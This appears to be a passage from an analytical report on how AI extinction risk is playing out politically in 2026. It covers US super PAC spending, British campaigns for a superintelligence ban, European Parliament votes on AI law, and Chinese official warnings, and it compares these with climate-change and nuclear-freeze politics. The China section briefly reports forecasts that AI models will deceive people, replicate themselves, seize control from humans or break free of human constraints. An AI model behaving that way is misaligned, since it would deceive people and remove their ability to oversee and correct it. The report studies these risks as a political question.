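Win rates are also a poor measure of a super PAC's influence, because these groups often give modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which buys goodwill and improves their record. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, advertised a success rate of about 92%, but White shows that it won all 74 of the races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. AI groups were even more cautious in the autumn. Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the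 general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Its wins in safe seats are not evidence of influence, and its three Republican losses are too few to establish that voters punished candidates for taking its money.

The advertisements rarely mentioned AI, so many voters could not have responded to the issue through them. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*, an aggregator's summary, reports that both networks' advertisements in the primaries focused on subjects such as immigration, health care and Trump. A voter in Florida may have seen several advertisements for Singer without learning that an AI safety group had paid for them.

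Data centres were the AI issue that voters could judge directly. According to Gage, voters chose to restrict or block them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and almost 20 of the 41 were in Ohio. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter and that Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators that seek tax breaks. In South Carolina's Senate race, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her by about four points, although two super PACs had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham.

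These votes are strong evidence of local opposition, but they overstate how widespread it is nationally, because measures reach the ballot where people have already organised against a project. They are weak evidence of concern about existential risk, since residents may object only to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on electricity prices. Opposition to local data centres rose in both parties in Annenberg's surveys, and it crosses party lines more easily than fear of extinction does. A coalition against data centres may therefore include many people who would not support a treaty or a licensing law.

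### The label after the midterms

Public First gave money to both parties but was much less successful at ending the year with allies in both. Among the winners Gage names, four are Democrats and one is a Republican. Republicans in Congress may conclude that money from safety advocates cannot protect them in a bad year, while Democrats who won with that money have a reason to keep working with the network. Politicians could therefore come to see the network as Democratic even if it still treats the parties equally.

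Campaigners on both sides of the AI debate also gave voters party cues. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report that Merchant quotes. In Kansas, the pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future presented AI regulation to Republicans as a left-wing cause. It supported Marshall with an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", White reports.

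Vote totals cannot show whether voters have accepted the label. Voters who supported a Democrat because of the economy added to the party's majority without learning that Public First existed. In Pew's July survey, about half of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A pollster would have to ask the same question after the election to find out whether the campaigns changed this.

Ricketts's campaign is weak evidence that a Republican can gain from the network's support. Public First spent about $263,000 on his primary, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million opposing his rival in the general election.

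## Parties and governments in Britain, the European Union and China

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, did more than any other British politician to bring the risk of losing control of AI into government. As prime minister, he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three years later, a Labour MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In the European Union, some of the most senior people who warn about loss of control belong to the centre right, and in China the ruling party's journal has published the warning.

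### Three British prime ministers and no AI bill

A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that in an extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of AI completely. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration on AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests the most powerful models. But companies submitted their models voluntarily, and Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Many Republican state legislators in America took a similar position, calling AI's risks a major concern but preferring monitoring to formal rules.

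Labour promised more in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, which committed the party to binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's new government repeated the promise more vaguely in its first legislative programme, then put off the bill. Its later position was that existing rules already covered AI, according to Particle News' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI*.

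In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change looked like a concession to Washington because it came days after Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The institute continued to work on severe risks, and ministers said it would concentrate on the most serious dangers, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The AI ethics camp therefore lost more from the change than existential-risk advocates did.

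By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Few bills introduced this way pass unless the government gives them parliamentary time. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called the bill the wrong approach.

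People with other concerns also pressed for legislation. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that, a week after Sobel's speech, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new AI law and an oversight body covering the whole supply chain. A minister could meet much of that request without addressing superintelligence.

### Who supports ControlAI's campaign

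ControlAI, a British campaign group, has asked lawmakers one by one to sign a short statement. The statement cites the warning that AI could cause extinction, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, is the fullest account of the campaign. It comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI and shares some of its people, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

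By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still reported the number as "more than 125".

The account says the campaign had reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but this seems too high. If 125 people are 8.9% of the total, the total is about 1,400, roughly the membership of the Commons and Lords alone. That total would leave out the devolved legislatures, although 32 of the 125 signatories sit in them. Using Westminster figures for both, the share is about 6.6%. In the Commons, about 46 of the 650 MPs had signed, or 7%.

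The table estimates how many of the 46 signatures would have come from each party's MPs if they had been proportional to the seats each party won in 2024, because the count is not broken down by party. It leaves out the other parties, and by-elections and defections have since changed the seat numbers slightly.

| Party | Seats won in July 2024 | Share of the Commons | Expected among 46 signatories | MPs publicly linked to the campaign |
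|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 63% | 29 | Alex Sobel, Anneliese Dodds, John McDonnell |
| Conservative | 121 | 19% | 9 | John Whittingdale, Desmond Swayne |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 11% | 5 | – |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 9 | 1% | 0.6 | – |
| Reform UK | 5 | 1% | 0.4 | – |
| Green | 4 | 1% | 0.3 | – |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 1% | 0.3 | Ben Lake |

The names come from lgonza and from ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The campaign or journalists chose which supporters to mention, so the list shows the range of the campaign's support but not how it is divided among parties. A dash does not mean a party has no signatories. The Liberal Democrats, for instance, have a prominent supporter in the Lords, Tim Clement-Jones.

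McDonnell, from Labour's left, and Swayne, from the Conservative right, co-sponsored an amendment on AI emergencies in March 2026, though they agree on little else. Campaigners have an obvious reason to publicise such an unusual pair, and their website could still name both men if 40 of the 46 MPs were Labour members. The campaign would then be disproportionately Labour, though not by an enormous margin, because Labour holds almost two-thirds of the seats.

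Reform UK and the Greens have so few MPs that each party would be expected to supply less than one signature even if its MPs were as willing to sign as everyone else. The absence of either party from a list of supporters is therefore no evidence of opposition.

The Greens' 2024 manifesto called for a precautionary approach to AI's harms and risks and for cooperation with Europe on future dangers. Much of its AI policy concerned discrimination, workers' rights and artists' copyright, so the party is closer to the ethics camp than to ControlAI. But it could easily support limits on superintelligence on precautionary grounds.

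Reform's position is harder to infer. Its 2024 programme promised to scrap thousands of laws inherited from the European Union, which suggests little appetite for a new regulator. But the party also campaigns on national sovereignty, and Sobel appealed to that concern when introducing the bill. "Colleagues, we need to take back control," Sobel told the Commons, in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm. "Take back control" was the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union, a goal Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, spent most of his career pursuing. The party has not yet faced a vote in which it had to choose between opposing regulation and defending sovereignty.

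### Agreement or low stakes

Broad support may mean that politicians of all parties have come to the same view, or that they lose nothing by agreeing. The British evidence fits both explanations, and how much each applies varies from politician to politician.

There is some evidence that the signatories really agree with the statement. It openly mentions extinction and asks for binding rules, and a vaguer text would be easier to get signed. About half of the previously uncommitted politicians whom ControlAI met went on to sign, although those who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. A stronger request did not drive many politicians away. On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support Sobel's ban and to seek an international agreement. That is about three-quarters of the number at Westminster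 who had signed the milder statement by May, though the two lists may not contain the same people.

However, nobody who signed had to give anything up. Roughly half of the Westminster signatories are peers, who never face an election. A Labour MP who signs is only asking the party to keep its own promise, and a Conservative who signs can embarrass the Labour government for breaking it. The March amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It had 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, but the House had not considered it by May.

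The companies also have little reason to fight over a statement, because they talk to ministers. By lgonza's count, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and lgonza accepts that the figures do not prove undue influence. They do suggest that the industry thinks the decision lies with ministers.

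British politicians' support for binding AI rules seems to be more closely linked to whether they hold office than to their party. The Conservatives declined to legislate when they governed, and Labour promised a law in opposition but postponed it in government. Viscount Camrose, who was the Conservative minister for AI during the Bletchley summit, is now one of the best-known supporters of a campaign for binding rules. Unlike former ministers, serving ministers must publicly defend government policy, hope to attract investment and have to deal with the White House. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, the campaign urged Starmer to resist American pressure against strict regulation.

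If this explanation is right, a change of government would give some Conservatives a reason to stop supporting the campaign and some Labour members a reason to start. A vote on a binding rule would be the real test of current supporters if party managers told them to oppose it and journalists reported who obeyed.

### How the European Parliament voted

The European Parliament's records show the party divisions that are missing in Britain. Its members sit in political groups instead of national parties. The two most important votes were to approve the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, in March 2024 (523 to 46, with 49 abstentions) and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, in June 2026 (423 to 57, with 174 abstentions). The figures below, from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and its page on the Omnibus, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial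 intelligence*, are the percentages of voting members who voted for, voted against and abstained.

| Group, roughly from left to right | AI Act, 2024 (for / against / abstained) | Digital Omnibus, 2026 (for / against / abstained) |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14 / 72 / 14 | 20 / 76 / 5 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 91 / 9 / 0 | 76 / 4 / 20 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 99 / 0 / 1 | 88 / 3 / 9 |
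| Renew Europe (liberal) | 90 / 2 / 8 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| European People's Party (centre right) | 97 / 1 / 3 | 99 / 0 / 1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 64 / 14 / 22 | 17 / 0 / 83 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 77 / 2 / 21 | dissolved in 2024 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | founded in 2024 | 26 / 8 / 66 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | founded in 2024 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
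| Members in no group | 56 / 19 / 25 | 32 / 50 / 18 |

In 2024 the group most hostile to the Act was The Left, on the far left, many of whose members thought the final text gave police too much freedom to use biometric surveillance. Support for regulation was spread across almost all the other groups, rather than concentrated in one party as an American observer might expect. Among voting members from the two groups to the right of the European People's Party, 71% supported the Act.

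In 2026, a vote for the Omnibus was mainly a vote to delay regulation. The Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to give companies and standards bodies more time to prepare. It also banned "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Support among the groups to the right of the European People's Party was only 19%, but they were not defending the original Act. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reports that the Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) abstained because the Omnibus cut too little. The ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators* criticizes the burden left on smaller businesses.

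The Greens and The Left had the opposite complaint. They said the Union had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, though they welcomed the nudification ban. Three-quarters of the Greens then voted for the Omnibus, and three-quarters of The Left voted against it. Both sides of the vote therefore included members who wanted more rules and members who wanted fewer, who can be told apart only by their speeches.

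The broad coalition weakened while Parliament and national governments negotiated the final text. In March, Parliament had adopted its own version by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In the June vote on the negotiated text, 423 members voted in favour and 174 abstained. Three groups to the right of the European People's Party accounted for 135 of those abstentions.

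Votes also differed by nationality. Among voting members, 73% of Germans supported the Omnibus, compared with 10% of the French, 78% of whom abstained. Much of the French abstention came from the far right, which has a large delegation. But Szczepanski notes in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the French members of Renew and the Socialists also mostly abstained, unlike most of their groups. Two years earlier, 89% of French members had voted for the AI Act.

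### Loss of control in European politics

Neither vote measures concern about loss of control. The AI Act covers matters from social scoring to consumer complaints, and a member could support it without having thought about superintelligence. The provisions most relevant to loss of control require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess severe risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply and lists loss of control as one of four risks to consider. Experts drafted the code in consultation with companies and campaigners, so loss of control entered European regulation without a separate vote that could have divided the parties.

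The most prominent warnings came from the centre right. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission and a German Christian Democrat, quoted the 2023 extinction statement in her State of the Union address that year. In August 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, of Finland's conservative party, warned of AI escaping human control, as The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026) reports. In her address the following month, von der Leyen echoed Dario Amodei's warnings about advanced AI and pledged to curtail it. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether the Union could do so.

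*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate in Strasbourg in October 2026 in which there was broad support for international cooperation, including with China, but disagreement over how to govern AI. The debate included several comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty". Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compulsory testing before AI systems go on sale, and liability for harm.

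At home, the members split along more familiar lines. Soares reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said Greens and Socialists were on a "different planet". She thought they were asking for extra rules when European companies were already losing ground to American and Chinese rivals. Greens and Socialists wanted the Commission to revive a directive that would have helped people claim compensation for harm from AI. The Commission replied that national governments had been reluctant to adopt it.

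Voss and Kokalari both belong to the European People's Party group, so the group has an internal disagreement like the Republican one in Washington. Voss's proposals are at least as strict as many from the left. For a politician worried about competitiveness, a treaty has the advantage of binding American and Chinese companies as well as European ones, whereas a domestic liability law falls hardest on companies that do business in Europe. The same politician can therefore consistently support a treaty and oppose a liability law, even if both would make AI safer.

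In November the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. According to the Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), its many other proposals included new rights, electoral reform and an office to study AI's effects on democracy. Members who disliked giving the Union more power had good reason to vote no, whatever they thought about extinction. The resolution is not binding, and its 68% support is weaker evidence of fear about AI than it appears.

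All the members Soares quotes come from the Greens, Socialists, Renew or the European People's Party. Groups further right hold more than a quarter of the seats. Their wish to deregulate is well documented, but it does not show whether they consider loss of control a real danger.

### How a warning travels in China

China has no opposition party that could adopt existential risk as its own issue or accuse the government of ignoring it. Scientists, companies, ministries and local governments do disagree with one another, but mostly out of public view. Warnings gain authority as people with higher standing repeat them.

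Warnings about superintelligence in China began outside the government. *ChinAI Newsletter 14*, from 2018, introduced English-speaking readers to an essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang on taking superintelligence seriously. It called Zhao "the Bostrom of China", after Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book made the subject famous in the West.

Scientists with official standing then took up the subject. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, as predicting that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and calling for attention to existential risks. Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an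 international halt, so it has an interest in collecting the most encouraging quotations.

Academics, think tanks and commentators in China can influence policy without winning votes. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* draws on an idea of Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In this account, these groups form a "world of ideas" that suggests problems and solutions, and officials select from them, so policy does not come only from Xi Jinping, China's leader.

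In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee said in its AI safety framework that future systems might acquire resources, replicate themselves and try to seize control from humans. The next year, Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan were among the leaders of the new China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace how Chinese scientists and policy thinkers built the association, with links to the state. It gives foreign governments a Chinese counterpart to their own safety institutes and gives its members a recognised place to repeat their concerns.

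Development was always one of the aims, as the association's name suggests. Sheehan wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (August 2024) that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to technological progress and competition between states. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers raised. It also reports that Chinese developers promote publicly downloadable models partly on safety grounds, because cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them. Many American advocates consider the same models dangerous because nobody can recall them.

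### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan turns to something "more alarming", writing that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan also warns that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations, and that there might even be risks to human survival.

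The passage is one sentence in a long essay that uses the danger to humanity to support a diplomatic position China already held. Qing Yuan argues that these risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. The essay then criticises "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It presents the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai in 2026, as a better way to cooperate, and takes its principles from a speech Xi gave in July.

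The warning may still be sincere. A government can believe in a danger and still prefer the solution that suits it, as Americans who cite the race with China often do. The journal's editors also kept the warning when they had less need of it. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), a shorter version released on 27 November, drops the passage on export controls and the quotations from Xi but repeats the warning about survival word for word.

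jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in so authoritative an outlet. The same post adds some reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion instead of a change in policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. And nothing in the essay calls for slowing down.

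China's government appears to be planning a more ordinary kind of regulation. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These standards could reduce the risk of losing control of AI if they required developers to test for it. They could equally cover only content, privacy and cybersecurity, on which China already has many rules.

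Chinese companies are pursuing the process that the essay describes as dangerous. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese firms now take human-level AI seriously but not yet systems far beyond it. If officials shared that view, they might publish a warning about an intelligence explosion without seeing it as a reason to restrain anyone soon.

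A warning in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal, resembles a party cue, except that no rival leader sends a different one. That removes one cause of polarisation, but it also makes opposition harder to see. A reader in Washington can learn from Sacks's objections how much opposition a proposal faces, whereas a Chinese ministry that thinks the danger exaggerated has no reason to attack *Qiushi* in public. People may therefore be arguing a great deal elsewhere even though no dissent appears in print.

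Similar language about the risk has not yet led to much joint action. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes officials and scientists from China, the United States and Europe nodding as Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might threaten human survival, then going back to competing. The commentator suspects that defining the risk is itself part of the problem. The *Qiushi* essay, for example, goes directly from defining the danger to criticising American export controls.

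### What campaigners report from Canada and Germany

Campaigners who work in several countries can compare how lawmakers receive them, but they also want to appear successful, which could bias their accounts. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024.

lgonza reports that one staff member in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and that several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in the same amount of time. Canadian legislators may be more open to the message, or just easier to reach than members of Congress, whose aides handle most requests. The meetings are also weak evidence of whether the listeners regard the cause as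 left-wing or right-wing.

The German campaign looks less developed. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany lists one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. It calls on politicians to protect Germans from superintelligence, but the next sentence says that "Canada should negotiate" an international ban, apparently left over from the Canadian version. This suggests that the organisers use much the same text everywhere and have only begun to adapt it to Germany. One supporter is too few to associate the cause with the Social Democrats, but that could change if the next few came from the same party.

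ControlAI told Pinsent Masons that it was working with legislators elsewhere to introduce bans like Sobel's. The leading sponsors so far, Sobel in Britain and Bernie Sanders in the United States, are both on the left. A Labour sponsor is a practical choice in Britain because Labour has the majority, but an opponent in another country could cite both sponsors as evidence that banning superintelligence is a left-wing project.

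### The three cases side by side

The comparison below concerns loss of control and extinction, not AI regulation in general.

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early voices | Academics and campaigners, then a Conservative prime minister | A centre-right Commission president | A philosopher and scientists |
| Who speaks on it in 2026 | Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat, SNP and Plaid Cymru politicians | Greens, Socialists, liberals and the centre right | Scientists, state-linked bodies and the Communist Party's journal |
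| Visible resistance to binding rules | The government of the day | Part of the centre right, and groups further right | Little in public |
| Local AI industry | Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner | Mistral, a French company, is well behind the American leaders | Second only to the American industry |

Centre-right leaders raised the issue early in both Britain and the European Union, which made it harder for opponents to dismiss it as a left-wing invention. But early support from the right does not protect a cause once that side's leaders turn against it. In the United States, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel were early supporters, and the right attacked the cause anyway. Britain and the European Union differ in that no national leader there has called the danger a hoax.

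The strength of the local industry only partly explains political positions. China has a far stronger industry than the European Union, yet its ruling party's journal has printed a warning about human survival. Regulation is also contested in the European Union, where Kokalari and others argue that companies already behind cannot take on more rules. Industry seems to affect which argument politicians use against regulation. British ministers want investment, while conservatives in Brussels want to catch up.

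Election law may matter more. Britain limits how much parties and outside groups can spend on campaigns, and it bans political advertising on television and radio. An industry trying to defeat a British equivalent of Alex Bores could not do what Leading the Future did in Manhattan. Companies can lobby ministers in private, but this gives voters fewer cues about which party is on a company's side than attack advertisements do.

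Reform UK is the most likely source of a sudden change in Britain's politics on AI risk. It led most national polls in the second half of 2025, and it could adopt the White House's view of AI or treat superintelligence as a threat to national sovereignty. Either choice would give millions of its supporters their first cue on the subject.

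## What nuclear weapons and climate change show about national differences

Doubt that people are causing climate change is closely related to political leaning among Americans, but only weakly among Britons. In the 1980s, however, nuclear weapons sharply divided Labour and Conservative voters, while about seven in ten Americans supported a proposal to freeze the arms race. Neither public, then, is consistently more partisan about large dangers. The differences must come at least partly from how each issue reached voters and what campaigners asked for.

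### Climate scepticism in 25 countries

In spring 2016, researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories. Participants placed themselves on a left-to-right political scale and said whether they thought humans were causing climate change. The researchers dropped 1,291 people who failed an attention check, which left about 160 per country.

The correlation between being right-wing and doubting human-caused climate change was 0.44 in the United States, the highest of the 25 countries. It averaged about 0.08 in the other 24. The last column below converts each correlation into the number of people, out of every 100 in the more right-wing half of a country, who are also in its more sceptical half, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. If politics made no difference, that number would be 50.

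| Country | Correlation | Right-wing people in the more sceptical half, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 65 |
| Australia | 0.30 | 60 |
| Canada | 0.16 | 55 |
| Britain | 0.08 | 53 |
| Germany | −0.04 | 49 |
| India | −0.20 | 44 |

Guessing a Briton's view of climate science from their politics would be barely more accurate than tossing a coin. The same guess about an American would be right about two times in three, though many American conservatives still accept the science. In India, people on the right were slightly less sceptical than people on the left.

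The samples are small, so each figure is uncertain by about 0.15 either way. Britain's true correlation could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.25, but that whole range is below the bottom of the American one (0.30). Australia's figure is not reliably different from the American one, so the United States may be at the extreme end of a spectrum of countries rather than an exception.

The survey asked only about the cause of climate change, and Britons who agree about the cause may still disagree over fuel taxes. It also took place too early to capture any effect of Reform UK's campaign against emissions targets.

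### Whose signals turned Republicans against climate science

Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Many environmentalists blame fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks for spreading doubt. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on messages from Democratic politicians. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used a computer to track party cues in news coverage. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from politicians, especially Democrats. They argue that Republican voters became more sceptical in reaction to Democratic leaders' warnings.

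News coverage cannot establish cause and effect, because Democrats talk most about climate change when they are promoting a bill, which is also when the bill's opponents are most active. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment that tested party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiment provides better evidence, though people who do such tasks are not typical voters.

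Merkley and Stecula, quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, argue that there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign "directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way". But an industry can also influence the public indirectly, by persuading politicians and donors whose followers take cues from them, so both explanations could be partly right.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the best predictor of doubt about climate change among American conservatives, but had no influence on their doubt about evolution. Tesler also compared periods and countries and ran an experiment, and found that people's views on climate change shifted with the cues they received. Conservatives' doubt about climate change evidently often depends on prompting from politicians, unlike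 their doubt about evolution.

### The American freeze campaign

The campaign for a nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican, was among the first to propose a freeze. Maar recounts in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that Hatfield proposed a freeze on deployment in 1979, a year before the arms researcher Randall Forsberg published the campaign's founding document. When western Massachusetts voted on a freeze in November 1980, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Ronald Reagan for president.

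To keep this breadth, the organisers turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St. Louis, in the middle of the country, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In 1982 voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states where they were on the ballot. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

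These averages are not broken down by party, but they limit how far apart the parties' voters could have been. Reagan won 59% of the vote in 1984. If voters held the same views as the people polled, just over half of Reagan's voters would have supported the freeze even if all of the 28% who did not support it had voted for him. Similarly, a Gallup poll reported in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) found that 60% of evangelicals, whose support Reagan had personally sought, would favour a freeze agreement with the Soviet Union.

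Support for a nuclear freeze depended on it being mutual. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* describes a poll in which 72% supported a freeze, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage.

Politicians were more divided over the nuclear freeze than voters were. Seven Republicans helped pass the freeze resolution in the House Foreign Affairs Committee in June 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. Reagan lobbied hard against it, and it lost on the House floor by two votes. He told veterans that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the freeze's honest supporters, and later said that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed the campaign.

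Some freeze supporters also made the issue look partisan. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) describes television advertisements that one group had prepared against ten members of Congress, all Republicans. But positions on the freeze did not always follow party lines. In Washington state, the Republican Senate candidate, Doug Jewett, attacked the Democratic incumbent, Henry Jackson, for opposing it.

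The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes the opponents as mainly Republican. Illinois Issues (1983) found that only one member of the Illinois delegation broke with their party. By then the resolution required little, since the United States could go on modernising and deploying its weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983). Maar argues that politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections while weakening the proposal, and that Reagan's plan for a missile shield then took away its momentum.

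The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar resolution. The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost that year's presidential election by a wide margin. Most Americans still supported a freeze in a January 1985 poll by the Los Angeles Times (1985), so Reagan's victory does not show that the public had rejected it.

No freeze agreement followed, but Reagan and his successor negotiated deep cuts in nuclear weapons with Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Wittner credits the movement with much of this, noting that Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Some historians instead credit Reagan's own hatred of the weapons, and the talks would probably have achieved far less with an earlier Soviet leader. Either way, a Republican president pursued arms reduction after Democrats had adopted the freeze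 as policy.

### Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, a policy called unilateral disarmament. BASIC's *Trident in UK politics and public opinion* (2013) identifies two peaks of protest, from 1958 to 1963 and in the 1980s.

British voters differed by party on nuclear weapons before Labour adopted CND's demand. Clements's *Britain and the bomb* covers surveys from 1964 to 1997, in which Conservative supporters were consistently more likely to want Britain to keep its own weapons. Clements also reports a 1963 poll in which Labour supporters were about twice as likely as Conservatives to want to get rid of the weapons, though most supporters of every main party wanted to keep them.

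Labour's annual conference supported unilateral nuclear disarmament in 1980, when 26% of the party's voters thought giving up the weapons was a good idea and 61% thought it was a bad one. The party campaigned on the policy in the 1983 and 1987 elections. In an October 1985 Gallup poll (Laurence, 1985), 83% of Conservative voters wanted Britain to keep nuclear weapons as long as the Soviet Union had them. Labour voters were split, with 49% for keeping them and 44% against.

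Labour voters may have followed their party, since the share of them against nuclear weapons was 18 points higher in 1985 than in 1980. But the two polls asked different questions, and Labour's voters were not all the same people. Several of the party's leading figures left in 1981 to found the Social Democratic Party, and Labour's share of the vote fell from 37% in 1979 to 28% in 1983. If supporters of nuclear weapons were more likely to leave, opposition among the remaining voters would have risen without anyone changing their mind. The Liberal Party officially wanted American cruise missiles out of Britain, but 55% of Liberals in the 1985 poll wanted them to stay, so Liberal voters did not simply follow their party.

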